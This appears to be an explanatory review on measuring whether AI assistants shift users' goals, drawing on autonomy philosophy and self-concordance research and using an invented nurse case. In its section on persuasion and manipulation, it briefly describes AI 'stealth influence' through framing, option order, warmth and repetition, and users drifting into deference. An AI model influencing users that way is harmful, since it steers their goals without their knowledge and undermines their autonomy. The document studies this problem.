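# Measuring whether AI assistance changes whose goals people pursue

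## What does it mean to ask whose goals a person pursues with AI help?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to get things done and to get advice on what to do with their lives. Among 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), most of them frequent users, 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and only 12% never did. Some of these requests are about which goals to pursue. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts real requests by how much of the judgement the user hands over, and distinguishes a request for ways to identify fitness goals from the question "What should my fitness goals be?" An assistant that answers that question outright may change what a person aims for. Psychologists have studied for decades how to tell whether a goal is a person's own, and researchers who study AI assistance have begun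 to borrow their methods.

In an invented case, a hospital nurse asks an AI assistant how to get fewer night shifts. The assistant explains how to file a rota request, asks what she finds hardest about nights, and mentions that ward managers mostly work days. It then asks where she would like to be in five years. Forty minutes later, she has closed the rota form and has a shortlist of part-time management degrees, with an application due in March.

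We can't tell from the transcript alone what happened to her goals. Perhaps she had wanted to run a ward for years without putting it into words. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people asked to list their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important. Or perhaps she had no such wish, and the assistant gave her good reasons, which she weighed and accepted as she might have accepted them from a colleague. She may also have taken up the idea of the degree without thinking, because the assistant proposed it and it sounded sensible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations of this sort, in which users sought an assistant's approval for lifestyle choices, including career paths, and adopted its prescriptions without moral reasoning of their own. Or the degree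 may be a passing enthusiasm.

These readings can overlap, because a long-held wish can fade over the following months as easily as a borrowed one, leading her to drop the degree. All of them involve a goal shift, meaning any change in the goals a person holds or pursues after using AI, welcome or not. The worrying cases are unendorsed goal shifts, which the person would reject on learning how they came about and thinking it over. The nurse would presumably endorse the shift if she had discovered an old wish. If she took up the suggestion unthinkingly, she might or might not endorse it, and philosophers disagree about what sort of reflection would count.

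### Goals, values, preferences, plans and tasks

Psychologists have no agreed definition of a goal. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) quotes one that Elliot and Fryer drew from the literature, which is roughly a mental representation of something in the future that a person is committed to approach or avoid, and that guides present behaviour. According to *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for Australian exercise scientists, people who desire or intend an outcome do not have it as a goal until they are also committed to it, meaning willing to put feeling, thought and action into attaining it. By that standard, a nurse who says that a degree "sounds great" does not yet have a new goal, but one who has booked an open day probably does.

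Behaviourists object to this view of goals. B. F. Skinner held that no image of the future causes behaviour, and that a man who says he is looking for his glasses is reporting what has ended such searches in the past. Ramnerö and Törneke doubt that Skinner's account can handle goals such as world peace, which nobody has experienced, though they welcome its attention to a person's history. The dispute matters in practice because people often announce goals and then do nothing about them, or act against them, so a study that records only what people say they want misses whether they pursue it.

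A value is broader than a goal in this sense. *One and the same?* (Scharfbillig, Cieciuch and Davidov, 2024) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as aims, such as security and benevolence, that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in life. Preferences are more concrete, and economists traditionally infer them from choices, such as a nurse's decision to give up night pay to work days. A plan is a set of steps toward a goal, and a task is a single piece of work within the plan. The nurse may value family life, prefer days to nights, have the goal of running a ward, plan to study part-time for three years, and have the task of filling in a form tonight.

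### Means and ends

*Continuous goal representations* gives the example of watering the plant on a desk, which is an end, and using the watering can from the kitchen, which is a means. Most human goals are both means and ends. Molinaro and colleagues arrange goals in a network, where asking "why?" leads up to the broader objective a goal serves and asking "how?" leads down to the steps that would achieve it. A person may want fewer night shifts in order to sleep, and want sleep in order to be patient with their children. An assistant helps with means when it answers a "how?" without changing the objective above it, and it influences ends when the person comes away with a different objective.

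The nurse's degree could be either a means or an end. One test is whether she would still apply if the hospital moved her to permanent day shifts tomorrow. If not, the degree was a means to the end she arrived with. If so, she has acquired a new end or found an old one. Even help with means alone can damage a person's ends, because an action that advances one objective may impede another. Three years of evening coursework, for example, could take away the family time she wanted fewer night shifts for.

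An assistant can influence a person's goals by filling in the details. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, traced who introduced each requirement in 638 logs of people working with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75 to 89% of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of work. The models rarely set the overall objective, but their share grew as the goals became more specific. These were task goals, such as a day's itinerary in Manhattan, and the split may not hold for careers. Still, the pattern suggests checking who supplies the details of a larger goal too. If the nurse decides on "some kind of qualification" and the assistant fills in "management, part-time, starting in September", she has set the direction, but the assistant has supplied most of what she will spend three years doing.

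The fact that the nurse made the final choice is little help in deciding whose goal she is pursuing, because she picks the degree herself on every reading of her case, including the one in which she barely thought about it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that keeping the final say over an AI-made product does not by itself give a user control over the action the product carries out.

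### Why the usual measures of assistance do not settle the question

Researchers mostly judge assistance by how well and how fast people complete a given task. Of 77 studies in the review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), 24 reported effectiveness, 15 efficiency, 10 accuracy and two learning speed. Molinaro and colleagues find the same emphasis in attempts to estimate the value of AI tools, which centre on output volume, time saved and the quality of predefined tasks. All these measures take the goal as fixed, so they can't show whether the assistant uncovered the nurse's wish or planted it. In either case, her shortlist may be accurate, and she may have compiled it in forty minutes instead of two weekends. Scored against her original request, the conversation would count as a failure, since she never filed the rota form. Molinaro and colleagues reasonably point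 out that discovering a more important goal can be a good outcome despite a lower completion rate.

Inspecting the finished product doesn't reveal whose goals shaped it either. Kim and colleagues imagine one student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from the AI, and another who dictates every goal and constraint and uses the AI as a typist. A reader with only the two essays could not tell which student produced which.

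People can be satisfied with help for reasons that have little to do with where their goals came from, although satisfaction looks more promising in that it at least concerns the person. The nurse, for example, could leave the conversation elated on any of the four readings. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits. Users most often reported being better able to shape their lives according to their own wishes. These users tended to carry on after serious errors. One business owner kept using a chatbot that had failed to produce a promised investor presentation ten hours before the meeting. Beacock and colleagues warn that a felt gain may not translate into a real or lasting one.

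Appropriate reliance, which researchers developed to improve on measures of trust and satisfaction, fails for a different reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that use it. A person relies appropriately when she follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice, so measuring this requires somebody to know the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues observe that personal questions usually have no correct answer. A researcher could check whether the nurse believed true statements about entry requirements and doubted false ones, but she might judge them all correctly and still have adopted the ambition itself without thinking about it.

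### Four constructs from psychology

The usual measures leave out goal ownership, which is whether a goal belongs to the person who pursues it. Ownership includes where the goal originated, whether the person endorses it, whether it fits her, and whether it feels like hers. Four bodies of psychological research are relevant to these parts.

Self-determination theory is a theory of motivation which holds that people do best when they act for reasons they endorse and satisfy their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with other people). *From Motives to Optimal Functioning* explains that the theory separates autonomous reasons for pursuing a goal, such as interest and personal conviction, from controlled ones, such as guilt, reward and pressure. The theory also allows for internalization, in which a person comes to endorse a goal that came from outside, so the assistant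 mentioning the degree first does not by itself show that the goal isn't the person's own.

*Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being* (Sheldon and Elliot, 1999) defines self-concordance as the consistency of a goal with a person's developing interests and core values. In the paper's model, people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals and gain more well-being from reaching them.

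Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". Earlier work by Pierce and colleagues traces this feeling to controlling the thing, investing oneself in it and knowing it closely. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) adopts this account and applies it to AI-written goals.

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Laboratory studies have mostly examined simple acts, such as pressing a button that sounds a tone. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) argues that generative AI makes an earlier stage more important. Kong calls this stage decision-level agency, the experience of having made the decision oneself, whether or not any movement follows.

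Chi and colleagues note that a goal may match a person's interests and still feel imposed, and that a goal someone wrote herself may feel like her own even though its content is mundane. The nurse, for example, might find that management suits her exactly and still feel that the idea was never hers.

### From a construct to a number

Researchers cannot observe ownership or autonomy directly, so they have to operationalize them, which means specifying a procedure for measuring them indirectly: which questions to ask, which behaviour to record, and how to combine the answers. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in four levels for the evaluation of AI systems. Researchers start with a broad concept, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument that matches the definition, and use the instrument to obtain measurements. This separates disagreements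 about the definition from disagreements about the instrument.

Self-concordance shows how a broad concept is narrowed into a measure. The concept is that some goals suit a person better than others. Sheldon and Elliot defined this as consistency with the person's interests and values, and their instrument asked about reasons. In one of their studies, according to the World Database of Happiness, 169 American students listed ten things they were typically trying to do in daily life, then reported why they pursued each. They did this using four statements, one of which was that somebody else wanted it or the situation demanded it. Such reports are an indirect measure of whether a goal suits someone. For example, a nurse who has forgotten the assistant's part in her decision may sincerely report that she finds management interesting.

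Researchers therefore need to check an instrument's validity, or whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Wallach and colleagues list several kinds of evidence, including that a measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not merely track something else (discriminant validity). An ownership scale on which cheerful people always scored high would lack discriminant validity.

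### How to read the results of an experiment

Suppose nurses who discuss their careers with an AI assistant enrol in more degrees than nurses who do not. The assistant may not be the cause, because nurses who already want a change may be more likely to start such conversations. Random assignment addresses this problem by making the groups differ beforehand only by chance. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, 470 American adults wrote a reflection on their past year and were then randomly assigned either to write three goals themselves or to retype three that a language model gave them.

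Preregistration means researchers file their hypotheses, and usually their planned analyses, before they collect the data, which makes it harder to present a lucky finding as a prediction. It also keeps failed predictions on record. Chi and colleagues had predicted that people with model-written goals would feel at least as capable of achieving them, but they felt less capable.

The size of a difference between groups often appears as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

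d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the group's average. If nurses who set their own goals average 5.0 on a seven-point scale of felt ownership, nurses who receive goals average 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 69% of the nurses who set their own goals score above the average for those who received them, compared with 50% if there were no difference. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, the ownership averages were 6.22 and 4.19 and the combined standard deviation was about 1.47, which gives a d of 1.38, a very large effect. However, d describes groups and can't be used to tell which individuals changed.

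Any such figure comes from a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of a study, would capture the true value 95% of the time. With 50 nurses in each group, a d of 0.5 has an interval of about 0.10 to 0.90, so the true effect could be trivial or large. With 500 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.37 to 0.63. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

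Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. Participants with model-written goals were 1.52 points less committed to them, on a seven-point scale, than participants who wrote their own. They also reported about two points less ownership, and each point of ownership was associated with roughly 0.6 of a point of commitment. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the gap attributed to ownership. For people of average general self-confidence, Chi and colleagues estimated it at 1.29 points, with a confidence interval from 1.08 to 1.52, which is most of the gap. This is weaker evidence of causation than the size of the estimate suggests, because the study randomized who wrote the goals but not who felt ownership, and participants rated ownership and commitment in the same sitting. Someone who disliked the goals she received would have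 scored low on both, and the difference in commitment would have been attributed to ownership.

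## What makes a goal a person's own?

Before anyone can measure goal ownership, they have to decide what would make a goal belong to someone. There are four main candidates:

- Origin: the person thought of the goal.
- Endorsement: the person wants to have it.
- History: the person would not reject the way it formed.
- Fit: the goal matches values the person has held for a long time.

These standards require different measurements and can give different results for the same goal. The philosophers who worked on them were mostly writing about autonomy (self-government) and moral responsibility, so their conclusions do not always apply to goals. Their test cases are still useful because most involve people whose desires have a suspicious source.

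### Origin

Who first suggested a goal is a poor test of whose goal it is, although it is the easiest test to apply to a conversation with an AI assistant, because the transcript records who mentioned what first. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody is self-made, so we can't explain our values without mentioning what influenced us as we developed. Someone who became a nurse because her mother was one did not think of nursing by herself. If that means the goal isn't hers, then hardly anyone has a goal of their own, and a goal suggested by an AI assistant is no less a person's own than one that came from a parent.

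Through internalization, a goal that came from someone else can also become more a person's own. A student may enter medicine to please her parents and, ten years later, practise it out of conviction. Her parents had the idea first, but it would be odd to say that she is still pursuing their goal and not hers. The fact that a goal came from within is also weak evidence that it is the person's own. An addict may wish he were rid of a craving that nobody suggested to him.

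Sometimes there is no fact about who thought of a goal. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review work going back to John Dewey, who argued that people form provisional goals while acting, rather than choosing them in advance, and adjust them as they see the results. The nurse complained about night shifts, and the assistant mentioned that managers mostly work days. She may have replied that she always ended up organising the ward anyway, in which case it would be hard to say where in the conversation her ambition to become a manager began.

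A goal's origin is still worth recording as evidence about its history. If the nurse brought up management before the assistant did, it is much less likely that the assistant planted the idea.

### Endorsement

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a standard that ignores where a desire came from. People have first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug, and second-order desires, which are about what to desire. Frankfurt gave most weight to second-order volitions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains as wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one that leads to action. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want that desire to lead him to act, so, as course notes from Pomona College put it, his will is not the one he wants to have.

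By this standard, the doctor owns the goal she got from her parents, and the addict does not own his craving. Both answers seem right. The nurse owns her goal if she is glad to want the degree, but not if she keeps returning to the course pages because she dreads falling behind and wishes she could stop.

Endorsing a desire might mean acknowledging that it is part of oneself, or it might mean approving of it. An addict can acknowledge his craving without approving of it, and most people have traits that are plainly theirs but that they would not defend. Survey respondents may therefore answer "this goal is part of who I am" differently from "I am glad to have this goal". Endorsement may also have no effect on what a person does. Scanlon observes that when Frankfurt's willing addict takes the drug, it is only a coincidence that he is acting on a desire he wants to act on.

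A deeper problem is why the higher desire should count as the person's own. If a desire must be endorsed by a higher one, the higher one seems to need endorsement too, and so on without end. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt first answered that a decisive identification with a desire "resounds" through all the higher levels. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that stopping there is arbitrary. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later conceded that the idea of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

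The regress need not trouble a researcher much, since a questionnaire has to stop somewhere. But a higher desire can be less authentic than the desire it is about. Marilyn Friedman imagined a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of that reluctance because it is disobedient. Her reluctance seems more her own than her disapproval of it does. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, accepts the case as an objection to theories that always treat the higher desire as more authentic.

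Manipulation is a worse problem for Frankfurt's test. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes Beth, who has been manipulated into wanting to study and also wanting to want to study. She passes the test. But Frankfurt, as quoted by Mele (2025) in *Moral Responsibility*, wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire then, as far as responsibility goes, "it really does not matter how he got that way", as long as the desire is also fairly well integrated with the rest of his mind. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends a similar position, arguing that forced manipulation wrongs its victims but that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility for acting on them.

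That may be right about blame, but endorsement is seriously flawed as a measure of goal ownership. The more thoroughly an influence changes a person's goals, the more they appear to be her own. If an assistant completely replaced a user's goals, she would endorse the new ones, and a survey would detect only the failed attempts.

### History

Christman's historical test addresses this blind spot. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out its three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

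- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended;
- her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her self-reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The test has to cover what a person *would* have resisted, because people seldom notice their desires forming. A researcher could go through the transcript with the nurse, point out where the degree first came up, and ask whether she minds.

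Christman raises the hardest counterexample to this procedure while criticising Robert Young, who held roughly that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning what produced it. Christman answers that conditioning could be so severe that the victim would learn everything and still approve. Christman's conditions on reflection exclude such a victim, but applying them requires someone to establish that nothing inhibited her reflection, and her word alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) adds that it is very difficult to separate reasoning that makes people autonomous from reasoning that undermines autonomy without already assuming an account of autonomy. Both difficulties also affect the idea of an unendorsed goal shift, which relies on the same kind of reflection.

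The way a person came to have a preference can be suspect even when nobody has manipulated them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. He calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox's preference changed because it believes the grapes are out of reach, not because of anything about the grapes themselves. Nobody gave the fox this preference, and the fox is content with it.

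The obvious counterexample is a person who sensibly adjusts her ambitions to her circumstances. Elster approves of this when she does it consciously, and calls it character planning. Colburn argues that Elster never explains how it differs from sour grapes. Both have causes, so causation cannot distinguish them. Consciousness cannot either, since people come to want food and sleep without deciding to, and there is nothing wrong with that. If planning means letting higher-order desires shape lower ones, then Friedman's obedient wife counts as a planner. Colburn proposes instead that adaptation always involves covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with such preferences.

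Suppose the nurse once hoped to move into intensive care, and the assistant told her that those posts nearly always involve night shifts. If she says "I gave up on it because of the nights", she is planning around a constraint. But if she says she never much liked the work, though her old messages to friends are full of enthusiasm for it, she seems to have talked herself out of wanting it, like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

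Mele's cases involve more drastic interference. In one that Cyr, in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, retells, Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. In stories of this type, manipulators give the sleeper a ruthless killer's values, and she acts on them the next morning. Mele expects readers to feel the pull of the view that she is not responsible, even though she is doing just what she now values. On the basis of such cases, Mele argues that people are not responsible for an action if four things are true:

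- their long-standing values ruled out even wanting to do it;
- they were responsible for having those values;
- recent manipulation, without their consent, suddenly and radically transformed the values;
- they now cannot bring themselves to do otherwise, or could do so only because of values that the manipulators implanted.

For people to be responsible, Mele requires only that certain things have not happened to them, not that they have the right kind of history. Mele's reason is the case of Athena, an imaginary being who springs into existence with adult beliefs and values. If she is possible, her values might be her own even though she has no past. Researchers could similarly look for specific kinds of interference in a conversation, which is easier than showing that every goal has the right kind of history. But Mele's four conditions are narrow. A forty-minute chat about rotas is very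 unlikely to meet them, and this would not show that the chat left the person's goals their own, because Mele never claims that these are the only conditions under which history matters.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A historical standard is only useful if we can tell which influences keep a goal from being a person's own. A friend who uses good arguments to persuade the nurse to get a degree changes her goals just as much as a con artist would. Philosophers agree that extreme influences such as brainwashing undermine a person's ownership of her goals, but *Personal Autonomy* finds no consensus on why.

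*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which concerns AI systems that behave like people, describes a "stealth influence" that requires no false statements. It works through framing, the order of options, warmth and gentle repetition, until one course of action feels like the user's own. This counts against the suggestion that manipulators deceive people, since everything the assistant told the nurse could have been true.

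Another suggestion is that manipulated people stop responding to reasons. We could tell the nurse that ward managers at her hospital take work home every evening, and see whether she reconsiders. This test would expose indoctrination that left her unable to question her attitudes. It would miss subtler interference, since a manipulator could in principle produce endorsements that respond to reasons very well. It would also wrongly rule out some goals that are a person's own. Othello may be too jealous to weigh the evidence about his wife, but murdering her is still his own act.

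The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes a more usable proposal in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Pettigrew considers preferences that people form under unjust social pressure, and points out that outside influence cannot be the whole problem, because it affects nearly all our preferences. The proposal therefore focuses on how the influence forms the preference. One of Pettigrew's characters, Holt, never wanted children but has one to escape the penalties that society and a partner impose on childlessness. Raising the child changes what Holt sees in being a parent. Pettigrew thinks that Holt could now give fully effective consent to having a second child, because the new preference came from sustained attention to its object.

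Pettigrew contrasts Holt with people who come to prefer self-denial because their families punished them for anything else, which left them little freedom to decide what to want. Others have always been told that only a productive life has value, and they lack the resources to decide for themselves, such as access to other ways of thinking.

In the nurse's case, we would check whether she looked into what a ward manager's week involves or relied on the assistant's description, and whether she heard of any other route to day work. A transcript would show some of this. Pettigrew did not devise the test for chatbots, and room and resources come in degrees, so the test will not sort every conversation into persuasion or manipulation. But it gives researchers things they can observe, which the term "covert influence" does not.

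### Fit

Several theories of autonomy locate a person's point of view in her long-term plans, her character or the things she stably cares about, and count a goal as hers if it fits these. Frankfurt's demand for integration is a mild version of the same idea. Checking for fit would reveal the change in Sally's values, since her new ones clash with her old ones, if someone had recorded the old ones. Without that record, the check might reveal nothing. Christman notes that manipulators could give someone a coherent set of desires, or an entire coherent life.

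People also change, sometimes in ways that are their own. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that older adults increasingly favour goals that offer emotional value and stability. According to *Personal Autonomy*, people can act out of character, or drop their plans and the values behind them, and still govern themselves. If a nurse who has put everyone else first for twenty years now wants a degree for her own sake, that goal would score badly on fit, though it may be the first in years that is really hers. A defender of fit could reply that self-sacrifice was never her deepest value. That might be true, but the defender then needs another standard for identifying her deepest values.

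Fit is also too loose a test of whether a goal is a person's own. Values such as security and benevolence are so broad that a management degree, a job in a day clinic and a teaching certificate might suit her equally well. An assistant could pick one of the three for her, and it would still fit her values.

### Goals that are still forming

People often have no settled goal for a new one to displace. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Even asking people what they want helps form their answer, which can depend on the wording and order of the questions and on whether people choose options, rate them or put a price on them. The assistant's question about the next five years could therefore have created the ambition it seemed to uncover, and a researcher's questionnaire could do the same.

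Mele discusses a related problem about young children, who have no long-standing values for manipulators to overturn. In his example, manipulators give Mickey, a nice little boy, a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he is unkind to someone. Michael McKenna argues that how children get their first values does not affect their responsibility, since it is luck either way. Mele thinks it would still be unfair to blame Mickey, because he had already learned a little from the consequences of his own behaviour and would probably not have been unkind without the manipulation.

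Mele's point about what would have happened otherwise is useful for half-formed goals, because we can ask what the nurse would have wanted after a different conversation. If she would have been just as keen on teaching had the assistant mentioned that instead, then the assistant's suggestion largely determined her goal. That may be harmless, since people have to settle on something. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) treats as open questions whether assistants should preserve people's existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes, and what would make a change legitimate. When a goal is still forming, there is little to preserve, so it is hard to avoid asking what makes a change legitimate.

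### Choosing to defer

Some people would rather have someone else decide. If the nurse tells the assistant to pick a career goal for her, the goal fails on origin, but asking was her own decision. Some philosophers would still deny that she is autonomous, because they think autonomy requires forming one's desires and plans free of constraint by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual objection that this requirement rules out anyone who freely and rationally chooses to live under another's authority, and so reserves autonomy for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable. Christman goes further, arguing that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way.

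Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, allows for deference, and even submission, as long as the person competently authorises it when it begins or as it continues. This condition suits AI assistance because people may drift into deferring without deciding to. *Situating Vulnerability* describes users who, over long use, stop formulating their own reasons and stop consulting people who might disagree. Buijsman and colleagues warn that AI decision support in fields such as medicine and finance may shift people's values without their noticing. Researchers should therefore find out whether people chose to defer to the AI, and whether they would choose to do so again today.

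### The nurse's degree under each standard

The assistant mentioned the degree first, so if we judge by origin, getting the degree is not her own goal, though working fewer night shifts is. The result is the same whether she had wanted to run a ward for years, considered the suggestion carefully, accepted it without thinking, or was briefly carried away.

Her endorsement that evening is no more informative, because she could be delighted in all four cases. Asking her again in March might show that her enthusiasm was temporary, but it could not show whether a wish that had faded was an old one of her own or one she had borrowed.

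To apply the historical standard, suppose a researcher shows her the transcript and tells her that the assistant suggests management to most tired nurses. She might say it was a good idea anyway, or she might feel steered. Her reaction would help show whether she had accepted the suggestion carefully or thoughtlessly. It would be less informative if she had already paid a deposit, because she would have a motive to defend the idea.

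To judge whether the degree fits her, we need to know what she valued before the conversation. It suits her if she has long enjoyed training junior staff and sorting out the ward's problems, but probably not if bedside care is what she loves. Even if the degree suits her, she may have accepted the suggestion without thinking and been lucky.

The clearest sign of trouble would be a goal that the assistant raised, that conflicts with the person's earlier values, and that the person rejects after learning how it came about, even if they endorsed it at first. Most cases will be more mixed, and a single ownership score would hide where the four standards disagree, so researchers should report each one separately.

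| Standard | What one has to observe | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who first raised the goal, and who filled in its details | It disqualifies most goals that people get from family, friends and culture, and it lets in unwanted cravings |
| Endorsement | Whether the person wants to have the goal, both now and later | Successful manipulation also produces endorsement |
| History | How the goal formed, and how the person reacts on learning this | The same influence may have shaped the judgement with which she reviews it |
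| Fit | Whether the goal matches values recorded before the influence began | It counts against genuine changes of heart, and many different goals fit the same values |

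## What do self-determination and self-concordance scales measure?

Ehrlich (2022) reports in *Evaluation of the Happiness Through Goal-Setting Training* that most researchers who study why people pursue their goals use self-concordance. They ask people to rate several possible reasons for pursuing a goal, then score the goal by how far interest and conviction outweigh guilt and pressure. This measure comes closest to the endorsement standard of ownership, but the scores don't show who suggested the goal or how the person came to accept it.

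### Reasons for doing homework

In 1968 the psychologist Richard deCharms distinguished people who feel like the "origin" of their actions from people who feel like a "pawn" of outside forces. Ryan and Connell (1989), in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, pointed out that pressure can also come from inside, and they wanted a measure that included it. A girl who does her homework because she would be ashamed not to may feel that she has no choice, even if nobody is making her do it.

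They began by asking schoolchildren why they did their homework and classwork, answered questions in class and tried to do well. They then sorted the reasons into four categories:

- External: the child is obeying a rule or avoiding punishment.
- Introjected: the child wants to avoid guilt or shame, or to win approval. She has taken in a demand that once came from others and now enforces it on herself.
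- Identified: the child values what the work leads to, such as understanding the subject, even if she finds the work dull.
- Intrinsic: the child enjoys the work.

If these categories run in order from pressure to freedom, children who give reasons from one category should also tend to give reasons from the categories next to it, and less so from those further away. Ryan and Connell tested this with correlations, which run from −1 (one rating falls as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1. Among 355 children, doing homework because the teacher would yell correlated .30 with doing it to avoid shame, .12 with wanting to learn and −.16 with finding it fun. The ordering was the same in urban, suburban and rural schools. However, Ryan and Connell had dropped eight of their 34 reasons because the ratings varied too little or did not fit the pattern, and selecting reasons that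 fit makes the results weaker evidence for the ordering.

The categories did relate to other measures in sensible ways. In the children's own reports, introjected reasons correlated most strongly with worrying and self-blame after a failure, and every kind of reason except external correlated with trying hard. Parents and teachers also rated children with identified or intrinsic reasons as more motivated, but the correlations were only .14 to .26.

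Ryan and Connell warned that the reasons people endorse may differ from the causes of their behaviour, and that their questionnaire measures only the endorsed reasons.

### The self-concordance score

Sheldon and Elliot's four statements about personal goals match these categories. The World Database of Happiness reproduces the wording.

| Reason | Ryan and Connell's items for schoolwork (examples) | Sheldon and Elliot's items for a personal goal |
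|---|---|---|
| External | "Because that's the rule" | "because somebody else wants you to or because the situation demands it" |
| Introjected | "Because I'll feel ashamed of myself if I don't" | "because you would feel ashamed, guilty, or anxious if you didn't" |
| Identified | "Because I want to learn new things" | "because you really believe it's an important goal to have" |
| Intrinsic | "Because it's fun" | "because of the fun and enjoyment that it provides you" |

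Students rated each reason from 1 (not at all) to 9 (completely). Intrinsic and identified reasons count as autonomous, and introjected and external ones as controlled. The score is the difference:

self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external)

A goal can score from −16 to +16 on this scale. The 169 students in the first study averaged 3.89, with a standard deviation of 3.47, so their goals were typically somewhat more autonomous than controlled. Cao and Ma (2024), in *Establishing self-concordant goals*, instead used ratings from 1 to 7 and subtracted averages rather than sums, which gives a range from −6 to +6. A score of 3 therefore means different things in the two studies.

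### What the score predicts

In Sheldon and Elliot's model, people put more effort into self-concordant goals, which makes them more likely to attain those goals. Attaining them provides experiences of autonomy, competence and relatedness, which raise well-being. In the model, the benefit of attaining a goal also depends on how self-concordant it was.

In the first study, students rated their reasons for pursuing ten goals at the start of a semester, and their happiness at the start and end. Three times in between, they answered "How well are you doing?" for each goal, according to the World Database of Happiness. Self-concordance correlated .29 with happiness at the start and .19 three months later. After controlling for attainment, self-concordance alone did not predict the change in happiness. But students who made progress gained more happiness if their goals were self-concordant, although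 this interaction was small (standardized coefficient .11). Students also judged their own attainment, and someone who likes a goal may judge progress toward it generously.

Another of the three studies left out goals and tested only the link from need satisfaction to well-being. The last study used 73 students with three goals each. The World Database of Happiness lists their scores as having the same average, 3.89, and a wider spread. In this study, the interaction predicted need satisfaction, with a coefficient of .21.

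Later research supports the chain better than it supports the interaction. *Goal Striving, Coping, and Well-Being* followed 97 British athletes and found that autonomous motives at the start of the season predicted effort in the middle, which predicted attainment at the end. *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being* (Sezer, Riddell and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 77 articles and found that self-concordance correlated above .40 with a group of measures that included effort and commitment, and more moderately with progress. Of the few later tests of the interaction, one found it, but a model without it fit the data better. Another found no interaction, and an unpublished one found the reverse of what Sheldon and Elliot predicted.

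Sezer and colleagues caution that most of this evidence is correlational. People may try harder because they believe in a goal, or come to believe in it because they have tried hard and it is going well. Results also varied so much between studies that the plausible range of results for a new study often included no relation. The scale does seem to measure something that matters for whether people stick with a goal, but this would be just as true of a goal somebody had recently talked them into, provided they now believed in it.

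### Two nurses with the same score

Suppose two nurses are both applying for management degrees, and each rates her reasons from 1 to 5.

| | Intrinsic | Identified | Introjected | External | Autonomous total | Controlled total | Self-concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Second nurse | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | +2 |

The first nurse strongly believes in the degree, expects to enjoy it moderately, and would feel guilty if she gave it up. The second thinks the degree is fairly important and has almost no other reason to pursue it. The first could easily enroll and worry about it, while the second lets the deadline pass.

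The same problem affects measurements of change. If one nurse gave the first set of ratings in January and the second set in March, after weeks of conversations with an assistant, her self-concordance score would be the same both times, even though her conviction had fallen by two points and her guilt by three. A researcher who reported only that score would find no change in her motivation.

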